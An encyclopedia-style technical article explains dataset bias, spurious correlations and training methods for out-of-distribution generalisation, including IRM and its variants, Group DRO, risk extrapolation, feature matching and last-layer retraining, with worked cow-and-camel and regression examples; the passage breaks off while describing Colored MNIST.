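# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation and bias mitigation methods

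## Dataset bias as a difference between distributions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict correctly on data that differ systematically from its training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal's name, and developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. Models that pass this test often fail on other data because they rely on some regularity in the collection that has little to do with the task. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a case from 2018 in which a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place the marker slightly differently, so its position helped predict how common the disease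 was among a hospital's patients.

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) defines a dataset bias as a correlation between an input feature and the label that is not guaranteed to hold outside the dataset. The correlated feature is called a shortcut, or spurious feature. The task signal is the set of features that define the task and still predict the label when the bias changes.

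Researchers have proposed many training methods to make models ignore shortcuts, and they test them on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed test procedure. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers construct both the data and the bias. A semi-synthetic benchmark adds an artificial bias to real data, and a naturalistic benchmark uses real data with a bias that arose by itself. The same method can perform very well on one type of benchmark and not help at all on another, and much of the debate in the field is about which result to believe.

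### Why pooled training uses the shortcut

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the stock example of a hypothetical network that learns from photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. In the example, the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one country's collection and 90% in the other's. Each collection is an environment, or domain, which is a subset of the data from one set of conditions, with its own distribution of inputs and labels.

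Suppose two image collections from different countries are the same size, and each has as many cows as camels. In the first, 80% of the cows are on pasture and 80% of the camels are on sand. In the second, both figures are 90%. The remaining cows are on sand and the remaining camels are on pasture. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is then right on 80% of the first collection, 90% of the second and 85% of the two combined. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average error. Pooling leaves only the 85% figure, which doesn't show that the association differed by ten percentage points between countries.

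Arjovsky and colleagues use MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, as an example of how shuffling loses useful information in ordinary practice. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but it also removed the evidence of what stays stable from writer to writer.

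A network may use the grass to classify an image even when the cow is in plain view. One explanation is that the task signal, here the animal's shape, is often imperfect. If shape identifies only 75% of the animals because many are distant or half hidden, a background that identifies 85% is the better predictor. Another explanation is simplicity bias. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights, tends to find simple patterns first, and the difference between a green and a beige background is simpler than the outline of an animal.

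Neither explanation is the whole story. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the task signal determines the label completely and is easy to learn, while the shortcut is only partly predictive. Their classifiers used the shortcut anyway. They trace this to two imbalances in the data:

- **Geometric skew.** Separating all the training examples by the task signal alone takes larger weights than separating just the few exceptions. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the background for the majority and adds enough task signal to correct the minority.
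- **Statistical skew.** While cows on grass outnumber cows on sand, gradient descent puts weight on the background early and removes it very slowly. A training run of realistic length ends with some of that weight still in place.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) similarly hypothesises that machine learning systems in general quickly learn a simplistic pattern that covers most of the examples and memorise the ones that contradict it. Training error then falls to zero, and the training record shows no sign of a problem.

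### The formal set-up

Write e for an environment and P^e(X,Y) for its joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Let f be a predictor and ℓ a loss, a number that grows with the size of a mistake. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X,Y) distributed according to P^e.

ERM minimises the average of this quantity over the training data. The out-of-distribution goal is to find the f that minimises

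max R^e(f), over all e in E_all,

where E_all contains the training environments together with others that nobody has observed. The maximum may look needlessly pessimistic. Nagarajan and colleagues defend it on practical grounds: most datasets offer no more than three or four training environments, too few to estimate how likely any future environment is, so an average over future environments would have no basis.

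Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which both goals can be worked out by hand. X1 is random noise with variance v. The target Y is X1 plus fresh noise, also of variance v. X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2, the shortcut. The two training environments have v = 10 and v = 20.

The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X1 the weight 1/(v+1) and X2 the weight v/(v+1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other, and the mean squared error is below 1 in both. Predicting from X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 1 whatever v is, but the errors are 10 and 20. Dropping the shortcut, X2, therefore multiplies the training error by eleven in one environment and by twenty-one in the other, so no method that minimises average training error would do it. But suppose E_all includes every environment in which something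 sets X1 or X2 to a fixed value, however large, while the noise in Y stays within a finite range. Setting X2 does not change Y, so the error of any linear predictor that puts weight on X2 grows without limit as the value grows. Setting X1 changes Y by the same amount, so when X2 has no weight, the error also grows without limit unless the weight on X1 is 1. Predicting Y by X1 is therefore the only linear rule whose worst-case risk is finite.

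All of this depends on what E_all contains. Bell and Wang observe that it cannot contain every distribution, because every correlation fails in some distribution. Theorists therefore usually limit E_all to interventions, which are changes in how some of the variables arise. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for a valid intervention: the causal graph has no loops, the expected label given its causes stays the same, and the variance of the label given its causes stays within a finite range. Researchers rarely know the causal graph for photographs or text, so they choose environments by judgement. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher of science Federica Russo, who wrote that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing them, and he considers this lack a central obstacle for the field.

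### Counting a bias in ten pictures

An example with ten animal pictures is enough to define the quantities that experimenters vary. Eight of the pictures have pasture or sand in the background, and two have a grey wall.

| Picture | Animal | Background | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cow | pasture | bias-aligned |
| 2 | cow | pasture | bias-aligned |
| 3 | cow | pasture | bias-aligned |
| 4 | cow | sand | bias-misaligned |
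| 5 | camel | sand | bias-aligned |
| 6 | camel | sand | bias-aligned |
| 7 | camel | sand | bias-aligned |
| 8 | camel | pasture | bias-misaligned |
| 9 | cow | grey wall | unbiased |
| 10 | camel | grey wall | unbiased |

A picture is bias-aligned if the shortcut points to the right label and bias-misaligned if it points to a wrong one. Bias prevalence is the share of examples that contain the shortcut, here 8 of 10, or 0.8. Bias strength is the probability of the label given the shortcut. It is 0.75 here, because three of the four pasture pictures show cows and three of the four sand pictures show camels. Dranker and colleagues express both quantities using the numbers of aligned (m), misaligned (n) and unbiased (k) examples. Strength is m/(m+n) and prevalence is (m+n)/(m+n+k), with m = 6, n = 2 and k = 2 in the table.

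A classifier that looks only at the background gets six of the first eight pictures right and guesses on the two with walls, so it scores seven out of ten on average. Ten new pictures with the same proportions would be an in-distribution (ID) test, and its expected score would still be seven. Reversing the bias, so that two pictures are aligned and six misaligned, gives an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The background classifier's expected score then drops to three, while a classifier that recognises the animals gets all ten right on both tests.

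Strength can be high even when prevalence is low. Suppose only 40 of 1,000 pictures have pasture or sand, and 38 of those are aligned. The strength is 0.95, but the shortcut can help with only 4% of the pictures, so learning or unlearning it has little effect on average accuracy. Dranker and colleagues found that earlier empirical work on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), one of the best-known remedies, had overlooked prevalence completely.

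In the cow example, "80% of cows are on pasture" gives the probability of pasture given a cow, whereas bias strength is the probability of a cow given pasture, which also depends on how many camels are on pasture. If there are as many camels as cows and 20% of the camels are on pasture, both probabilities are 80%. If there are nine cows for every camel and the same proportion of each animal is on pasture as before, the bias strength of pasture is 97%. A change in how common the labels are can therefore change bias strength even if these proportions stay the same.

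### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Two distributions can differ in their inputs, P(X), which is called covariate shift, or in how labels depend on inputs, P(Y|X), which is called concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with posts on two social platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both platforms, but people post different things on each.

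Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure both in the same currency. Let t record whether an example ended up in the training set or the test set. The information that t carries about inputs and labels together then splits exactly in two:

I(X,Y; t) = I(X; t) + I(Y; t | X).

The first term on the right is covariate shift and the second is concept shift. They prove that training error and test error, both measured as the divergence between true and predicted label probabilities, must add up to at least I(Y; t | X)/(1−α), where α is the fraction of the data in the smaller of the training and test sets. So if there is any concept shift, a model that fits its training data perfectly must make errors on the test data. In their example, a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure is trained only on patients who complained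 of chest pain, and it overestimates cholesterol at every level of blood pressure. Covariate shift alone does not impose this minimum error. This is consistent with the ranking in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), where reweighting or aligning the data can often correct part of a change in the inputs but guarantees nothing once P(Y|X) has changed.

Whether moving cows to a beach counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the input is. If the input is the whole picture, with the animal in plain view, the label is "cow" in every environment, so P(Y|X) never changes and the shift is purely covariate. If the input is only the background, the probability of a cow given a green background falls from 0.75 to 0.25 when the bias in the ten pictures reverses, which is concept shift. This change fully affects a model that uses only the background, but not one that relies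 on the animal's outline. It is therefore safer to call it a change in the relation between shortcut and label than to call it concept shift.

*OoD-Bench* (2021) divides distribution shifts into diversity shift and correlation shift, which suits benchmarks better than classifying them by whether P(Y|X) has changed. In diversity shift, the test set contains kinds of input that the training set lacks, such as sketches after training on photographs. In correlation shift, both sets contain the same kinds of input, but these occur with the labels in different proportions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that whether P(Y|X) has changed has no answer for wholly new inputs, because the training distribution gives no value to compare. A model can cope with one of these shifts and fail under the other, so testing a photograph classifier on sketches gives little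 evidence of whether it depends on grass.

Large datasets differ in their inputs. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated an experiment that Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised in 2011, in which a network has to name the dataset that a picture comes from. With three large modern image collections, the network was 84.7% accurate on pictures it had not seen in training, compared with 33% for guessing. Researchers also call this dataset bias, but in a looser sense. The only labels in the experiment are the names of the collections, so it cannot show that any feature has changed its relation to a label such as "cow".

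### Three processes that create a shortcut

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how a feature can become associated with a label without causing it. Grunenwald and colleagues build on this account to distinguish three processes.

Dataset bias can arise when the label influences a feature of the input. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradicting sentences for such a dataset often add "not", so negation words predict the label "contradiction". This shortcut stops working when other writers contradict without negating. Colored MNIST, the best-known toy test in the field, imitates this process by colouring digits according to their labels.

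A feature and a label can be associated because they share a common cause. Suppose a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also give more helpful votes. A cheerful tone is then associated with helpful votes because both are more common for books. If books are rare in the training data but common when the model is used, this association changes. The problem is worse if the effect of product type on votes also changes, because the label's relation to its own causes is then no longer stable. Grunenwald and colleagues expect invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to fail in that case.

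The way examples are selected for a dataset can favour certain pairs of features and labels. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do. Horror then predicts a high score within the dataset, even if horror films in general are no better than others. A model that learns this association will overrate horror films when it has to score every film.

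Another division separates correlations that exist in the world from those that only the sampling creates. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls them world-induced and sampling-induced. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, the correlation is sampling-induced, and more careful collection would remove it. The correlation between ducks and water is world-induced. Collecting more or cleaner data would not remove it, because even a perfectly random sample of the world's birds would contain it.

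The right remedy also depends on the process that created the association. In the review example, Veitch and colleagues show that if a common cause created it, a predictor that ignores tone must give predictions that are independent of tone. If selection created a purely spurious association, the predictions must be independent of tone among reviews with the same label. These conditions generally conflict, and a method that enforces the wrong one may leave the shortcut in place or discard useful information.

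### Bias mitigation as a special case, and the dispute over "spurious"

Suppose a family of environments differs only in the strength of one bias, from strongly aligned to fully reversed, while the task signal stays the same. To keep the worst risk in this family low, a model has to do well even where the shortcut is misleading, so it has to mostly ignore the shortcut. In this sense, Dranker and colleagues call bias mitigation "a special case of o.o.d generalization". This framing is convenient because researchers can measure success as accuracy on a test set without first deciding what a model should pay attention to.

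Treating dataset bias as a difference between distributions equates bad correlations with unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past, and Lopez-Paz likewise discards as spurious whatever is specific to an environment. Statisticians instead use the word for a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang show the difference with the tides. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and would work quite well for prediction.

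Surveys of the field disagree as well. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, require that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes shortcuts that correlate perfectly with the label in the data. They instead call a correlation spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is, so the shortcuts in the same photographs depend on whether the task is to classify the bird or its habitat. Veitch and colleagues concede that spurious correlations have a "know-it-when-you-see-it character" and leave the analyst to decide which correlations are spurious.

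Bell and Wang classified the reasons that 287 machine-learning papers give for calling a correlation spurious; a paper could give more than one. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation does not generalise; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it is harmful; and in 18%, that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality. The most common concern is therefore stability, which the formal set-up captures, but fewer than half of the papers raise it.

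A correlation can be socially objectionable even when it is stable across distributions. Most nurses are women and most heads of large companies are men, so an image generator that depicts them that way reproduces a fairly stable fact, but critics can still object that it reinforces a stereotype. Automatic detection of abusive posts is a harder case. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so mentioning such a group is a reliable sign of abuse. A detector that relies on it will also flag harmless posts that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". If the correlation is the same on every platform, a method that discards only what varies between environments will keep it, and average accuracy on a new platform will not reveal the problem.

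The same mathematics applies to generalisation and fairness. Federici and colleagues treat the environment in generalisation research and the protected attribute in fairness research, such as sex or race, as the same kind of variable. The two independence conditions that Veitch and colleagues derive are known in fairness research as demographic parity and equalised odds. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether choosing between these conditions by causal structure is ethically sound. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) argues that every method for mitigating bias needs assumptions about which causal pathways to keep, and that some of these assumptions are ethical judgements. One of its medical examples is a disease that is more common among patients of one race because they have poorer access to health care. That pattern may well be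 the same in every hospital in a country, in which case adding more hospitals to the training data would not remove it.

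## The training methods under test

Pooled data cannot show which correlations will change elsewhere, so every method that tries to improve on standard training needs something more. This may be labels for the environment or the shortcut, unlabelled examples from the place where the model will be used, or an assumption about what networks learn first. Synthetic benchmarks provide most of this, but natural datasets often don't, so a method's requirements matter as much as its training objective.

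ERM, the baseline in nearly every comparison, needs only inputs and labels, and assumes that test data will resemble the pooled training data. In the earlier regression example, with noise variances v of 10 and 20 and equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM learns the best fit for v = 15, which puts a weight of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on the shortcut, X2. Still, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that a careful implementation of ERM performed about as well as the best alternatives across seven datasets.

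### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once. Writing w∘Φ for "apply Φ, then w", the problem is to

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

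subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the best classifier is the expected label given the features. The constraint then requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in all environments for every feature value h that occurs in all of them. In the cow and camel photographs, a representation that keeps only the background breaks the constraint because the background is more reliable in one country than in the other. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape meets the constraint if shape is equally reliable in both countries.

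The regression example allows an exact check. These are the least-squares weights for each choice of inputs:

| Inputs | Weights when v = 10 | Weights when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same weight in both environments. An empty representation would also meet the constraint, because it leaves the classifier nothing to use. But its mean squared errors are twice those of X1, so minimising the sum rules it out.

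### From the constraint to IRMv1

The problem is hard to solve because it has two levels. Any change to Φ changes the best classifier in each environment, so checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem per environment at every iteration of the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this in four steps.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the constraint that w be optimal in every environment with a penalty. The objective becomes the sum over environments e of R^e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

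Arjovsky and colleagues define D as the squared difference between the two sides of the equation that the best linear classifier satisfies, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. The more obvious choice, the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, can make gradient descent increase the share of the shortcut. Suppose Φ passes on X1 and c times X2, and w = (1, 0), which uses only X1. At c = 0 the shortcut is gone and the distance is zero. At any other c, the best weights are 1/(v+1) and v/((v+1)c), and the squared distance is (v/(v+1))²·(1 + 1/c²). This grows without limit as c approaches zero and shrinks as c moves away from it, so gradient descent would move c away from zero. In the same example, the penalty Arjovsky and colleagues use is c²v², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

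Training can still shrink the penalty without changing any prediction. Halving Φ and doubling w cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this drives it towards zero. Fixing w and training only Φ prevents this. In principle, it doesn't restrict the possible predictors, since a change in Φ can make up for any change in a non-zero w. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough for w, so they set w = 1, and Φ then outputs the prediction itself.

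For squared error, the remaining penalty is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. Other losses have this derivative too, which gives the general method, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ].

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in an environment. If it would, the fixed classifier is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

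For a predictor aX1 + bX2 in the regression example, the derivative is

2·[v·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

At the pooled fit, the derivative is about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so shrinking the outputs would reduce the error in the first and stretching them would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this fit, but their squares do not cancel. The derivative can be zero at both v = 10 and v = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, a = 1 has the lower error, so two environments are enough here to identify X1.

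That result holds only in the limit of very large λ. The minimum of the IRMv1 objective still puts a weight of about 0.23 on X2 at λ = 1,000, and about 0.11 at λ = 10,000. This happens because the penalty grows only with the fourth power of a small weight on X2, while the error starts to fall as soon as X2 gets any weight. If IRMv1 fails in an experiment, the reason may therefore be the choice of λ rather than a flaw in the principle of invariance.

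IRMv1 requires an environment label for every training example. It assumes that the strength of the bias differs between environments while the relation between task signal and label stays the same. Its penalty tests only whether rescaling the outputs would lower the loss, which is a much weaker test than comparing all possible classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee only for linear models with sufficiently varied environments. The objective is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

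### A changed penalty from 2025

The IRMv1 penalty stops working when a network has enough parameters to fit its training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the summed training risk is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change with w. A model that reaches a very low training risk through a shortcut therefore also gets a very low penalty. The problem is worst when the training environments are alike, because the shortcut then works well in all of them.

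The repair to IRMv1 borrows the idea of extrapolation from an earlier method, risk extrapolation. It squares the gradient for each example and then averages, whereas IRMv1 averages first and then squares. The resulting penalty, J_e, is never smaller than the old one. It is also linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of J_e over environments is the penalty for a mixture of them, and negative weights represent environments beyond the range of the training data. One version, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest such sum within a set limit. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the J_e plus γ times their variance. On Colored MNIST, ordinary IRMv1 brought its training penalty close to zero but did worse on the test environment than either new version, which fits the diagnosis.

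A drawback of the repair is that J_e is not zero for a perfectly invariant predictor if the labels are noisy. In the regression example, J_e is 4v² (400 and 1,600) when predicting Y by X1 and 8v + 12 (92 and 172) when predicting Y by X2, so the new penalty favours the shortcut. Yoshida and Slavakis tested regressions in which the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment, so their results don't cover this case.

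*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes another modification, which Lai and Wang proposed in 2024. They interpret the IRMv1 penalty as a measure of total variation, a quantity from image processing, and replace the average of squared gradients with the square of the average absolute gradient. The absolute version better preserves sharp features in images.

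### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) works directly on the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group by label and shortcut together, which gives four groups for the animal pictures: cows on pasture, cows on sand, camels on pasture and camels on sand. The objective is to

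minimise, over f, the maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g].

A classifier that uses only the background gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group error is 100% however rare such cows are. Minimising worst-group error also minimises the highest error across all test sets that mix the four groups in new proportions, because the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

To use Group DRO, researchers must know the shortcut in advance and label it in every training example, although the model does not need these labels at test time. If a large network fits all its training examples, the training loss is near zero in every group, and Group DRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that it then did little or no better than ERM on two of their three datasets. It helped much more when they prevented a perfect fit by penalising large weights far more strongly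 or stopping training early.

Group DRO also assumes that the training examples in each group represent that group well. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that this is doubtful for small groups, which the method relies on most. Their extension also guards against changes within a group, and allows for larger changes in groups with fewer examples.

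If the groups are whole environments, the method is much less effective against shortcuts. In the regression example, the second environment has the larger error for almost any predictor, so minimising the maximum error gives the best fit for that environment. This fit puts a weight of 20/21 on X2, slightly more than the 15/16 from ERM.

### Equal risks and similar gradients

Mixtures of environments that are 80% and 90% aligned only cover strengths between those two figures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) extends the range by allowing negative weights, as long as all the weights add up to 1. For the two photograph collections, weights of 8 and −7 describe an environment in which only 10% of the pictures are aligned (8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%). A rule based on the background, which has error rates of 20% and 10% in training, is wrong 90% of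 the time in this extrapolated environment. A rule based on shape that is wrong 25% of the time in both collections keeps the same error rate there.

The minimax version of the method, MM-REx, minimises the worst risk among such combinations. Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable and more effective:

minimise over f: Σ_e R^e(f) + β·Var({R^e(f)}).

Both versions need environment labels and assume that future shifts will be larger versions of the differences between training environments. Making the risks equal sometimes requires a higher error in the easiest environment, which is justified if the low error came from a shortcut.

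V-REx can also protect against covariate shift, which IRM does not address. If P(Y|X) for the full input is the same in every environment, the full input already meets the IRM constraint, so IRM does not favour models that predict well on rare inputs. V-REx does favour such models, provided the rare inputs raise the error more in some environments than in others.

V-REx penalises unequal errors between environments even when they come from noisy data rather than a bad model. In the regression example, Y is noisier in the second environment, so predicting Y from X1 gives unequal errors. The only linear rule with equal errors predicts Y from X2 with a weight of 1, which gives an error of exactly 1 in both environments. A large β therefore makes V-REx rely entirely on the shortcut, X2. Krueger and colleagues report the same weakness in their own regression tests, where V-REx did poorly and IRM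 succeeded when the noise in Y varied between environments.

Fishr, which Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, introduced, compares gradients instead of risks. Each training example has its own gradient, a list of the changes in the network's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. Fishr computes the variance of these gradients in each environment, written v_e, and penalises differences from the mean variance v̄:

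minimise over θ: (1/m)·Σ_e R^e(θ) + λ·(1/m)·Σ_e ‖v_e − v̄‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights and m for the number of environments. To save computing time, Ramé and colleagues often apply the penalty only to the final classification layer.

The variance of the gradients approximates the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the error rises when a weight changes. If the curvature differs between two environments, a small change in the weights can greatly increase the error in one and barely affect it in the other. Ramé and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has combined separate strategies for separate environments. Matching the variances is meant to favour a single mechanism that works in every environment. It also makes the risks more similar, because a larger loss tends to produce larger gradients, so Fishr probably shares some of V-REx's problems with uneven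 noise.

### Matching the distribution of features

An older family of methods aims for features that look the same in every domain. These methods come from domain adaptation, in which developers have labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain where the model will work. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add a penalty on the difference between the covariance matrices of the features in the source and the target, C_S and C_T:

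ℓ_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖²/(4d²),

where d is the number of features and the norm sums the squares of all entries. The penalty needs the classification loss beside it, because a network could otherwise satisfy it by mapping every picture to the same point.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which add a second classifier that predicts which domain each example came from. This domain classifier learns to reduce its own error, while the feature extractor learns to increase that error and to keep the error on the real labels low. A small extra layer makes this possible within ordinary training by passing features forward unchanged and reversing the sign of the gradient on the way back.

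Benchmarks of out-of-distribution generalisation usually provide no data from the test domain, so researchers match features across the training environments instead. Both methods then need environment labels, but unlike Fishr, they ignore class labels when they compare domains.

Ganin and colleagues base their method on a theorem that bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a measure of how easily a classifier can distinguish the domains, and further terms, one of which depends on the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. If no classifier works well in both, making their features look the same does not help. Krueger and colleagues describe a related failure when label frequencies differ between domains. If one country's collection has nine cows per camel and another has equal numbers, a classifier using features with the same distribution in both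 must predict "cow" at the same rate in both, and that rate is wrong for at least one of them.

Matching can also miss the shortcut. In the two photograph collections with equal numbers of cows and camels, half the pictures in each have a pasture background, since 80% of cows plus 20% of camels gives the same total as 90% plus 10%. A network that used only the background would already have the same distribution of features in both countries. In the regression example, exact matching would instead discard X1 along with the shortcut, because every linear combination of X1 and X2 has a larger variance in the second environment.

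Comparing the features separately for each label would reveal the background as a shortcut, because the share of cows on pasture differs between the collections. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses a comparison of this kind, but relies on the order in which the data were collected instead of environment labels. Training penalises features that would let a statistical detector find a change in distribution over time. The method assumes that the shortcut drifted during collection and that nobody shuffled the records afterwards.

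### Using the mistakes of a biased model

If a network learns shortcuts before the task signal, its early mistakes indicate which examples are bias-misaligned. Learning from Failure, a method by Nam and colleagues that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe and compare with their own, trains two networks side by side. The loss for the first network gives extra weight to examples on which it is already confident, which deliberately strengthens its bias. The second network gives each example the weight

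W = log f_B / (log f_B + log f_D),

where f_B and f_D are the probabilities that the biased and the second network assign to the correct label. Suppose f_D is 0.5. A cow on pasture with f_B = 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.07, and a cow on sand with f_B = 0.1 gets about 0.77.

Just Train Twice (JTT) is simpler. Liu and colleagues train an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of steps, collect the set of training examples it gets wrong, and then train a new model that counts each of these λ_up times:

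minimise over f: λ_up·Σ_(mistakes) ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ_(other examples) ℓ(f(x), y).

Stopping the first model early matters because a fully trained network might make no mistakes on its training data. A model that has learned only the background misclassifies two of the eight biased pictures in the earlier table of ten, the cow on sand and the camel on pasture. With λ_up = 3, each of these counts three times, so together they weigh as much as the six aligned pictures, and the bias strength falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

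Neither method needs environment or group labels for the training examples, but both depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the task signal. If it isn't, the mistakes will mostly be difficult or wrongly labelled examples, and giving those more weight may do harm. Liu and colleagues still use group labels to tune JTT, choosing λ_up and the number of steps by worst-group error on a small group-labelled validation set. They found these labels essential for tuning JTT and related methods. Nearly all the alternatives to ERM have settings like these, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them.

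### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) relies on the useful features that ERM already learns. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained with ERM learn features of both the object and the background, even when their predictions depend mostly on the background. This suggests that the problem is mainly in the last layer, which gives the background features too much weight.

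DFR therefore trains a network by ERM on all the data, keeps everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer to a small set in which every group has the same number of examples. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second step as a logistic regression on the existing features. Because the background no longer predicts the label in the balanced set, using it does little to improve the regression's fit. Someone still has to identify the shortcut and find enough misaligned examples to build the set, though far fewer than the number that must be labelled for Group DRO.

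The new layer can only use what the earlier layers pass on. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain the classifier on features selected from all the layers.

### Objectives, information and assumptions compared

| Method | Objective | Extra information | Main assumption |
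|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average error | None | Test data resemble the training pool |
| IRMv1 | Error plus squared gradient at w = 1 | Environment labels | Bias strength varies, but the task relation does not |
| mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 | Error plus an extrapolated penalty on per-example gradients | Environment labels | Test shifts extend the training differences |
| Group DRO | Error in the worst group | Group label for every training example | The groups capture the shortcut, and their examples are representative |
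| V-REx | Error plus variance of risks | Environment labels | Test shifts extend the training differences, and noise is similar everywhere |
| Fishr | Error plus differences in gradient variance | Environment labels | A shared mechanism produces similar gradients |
| CORAL | Error plus difference in feature covariance | Environment labels, or unlabelled target data | Useful features have the same covariance everywhere |
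| DANN | Low label error and high domain-classifier error | Environment labels, or unlabelled target data | One classifier on domain-independent features works everywhere |
| Learning from Failure | Error weighted by a biased model's mistakes | Group labels for tuning | Networks learn the shortcut first |
| JTT | Error with extra weight on early mistakes | Group labels for tuning | Early mistakes are mostly bias-misaligned |
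| DFR | Average error, then last-layer error on balanced data | Small group-balanced set | The features already contain the task signal |

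## Fully synthetic tests

Most researchers who propose a variant of IRM try it on a toy problem first, usually Colored MNIST, which appeared in the original 2019 IRM paper.

### How Colored MNIST works

The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. The handwriting is real, but the classes, the errors in the labels and the colours are artificial. Arjovsky and colleagues make each example in four steps:

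1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Pick the colour that matches the resulting label, green for 0 and red for 1.
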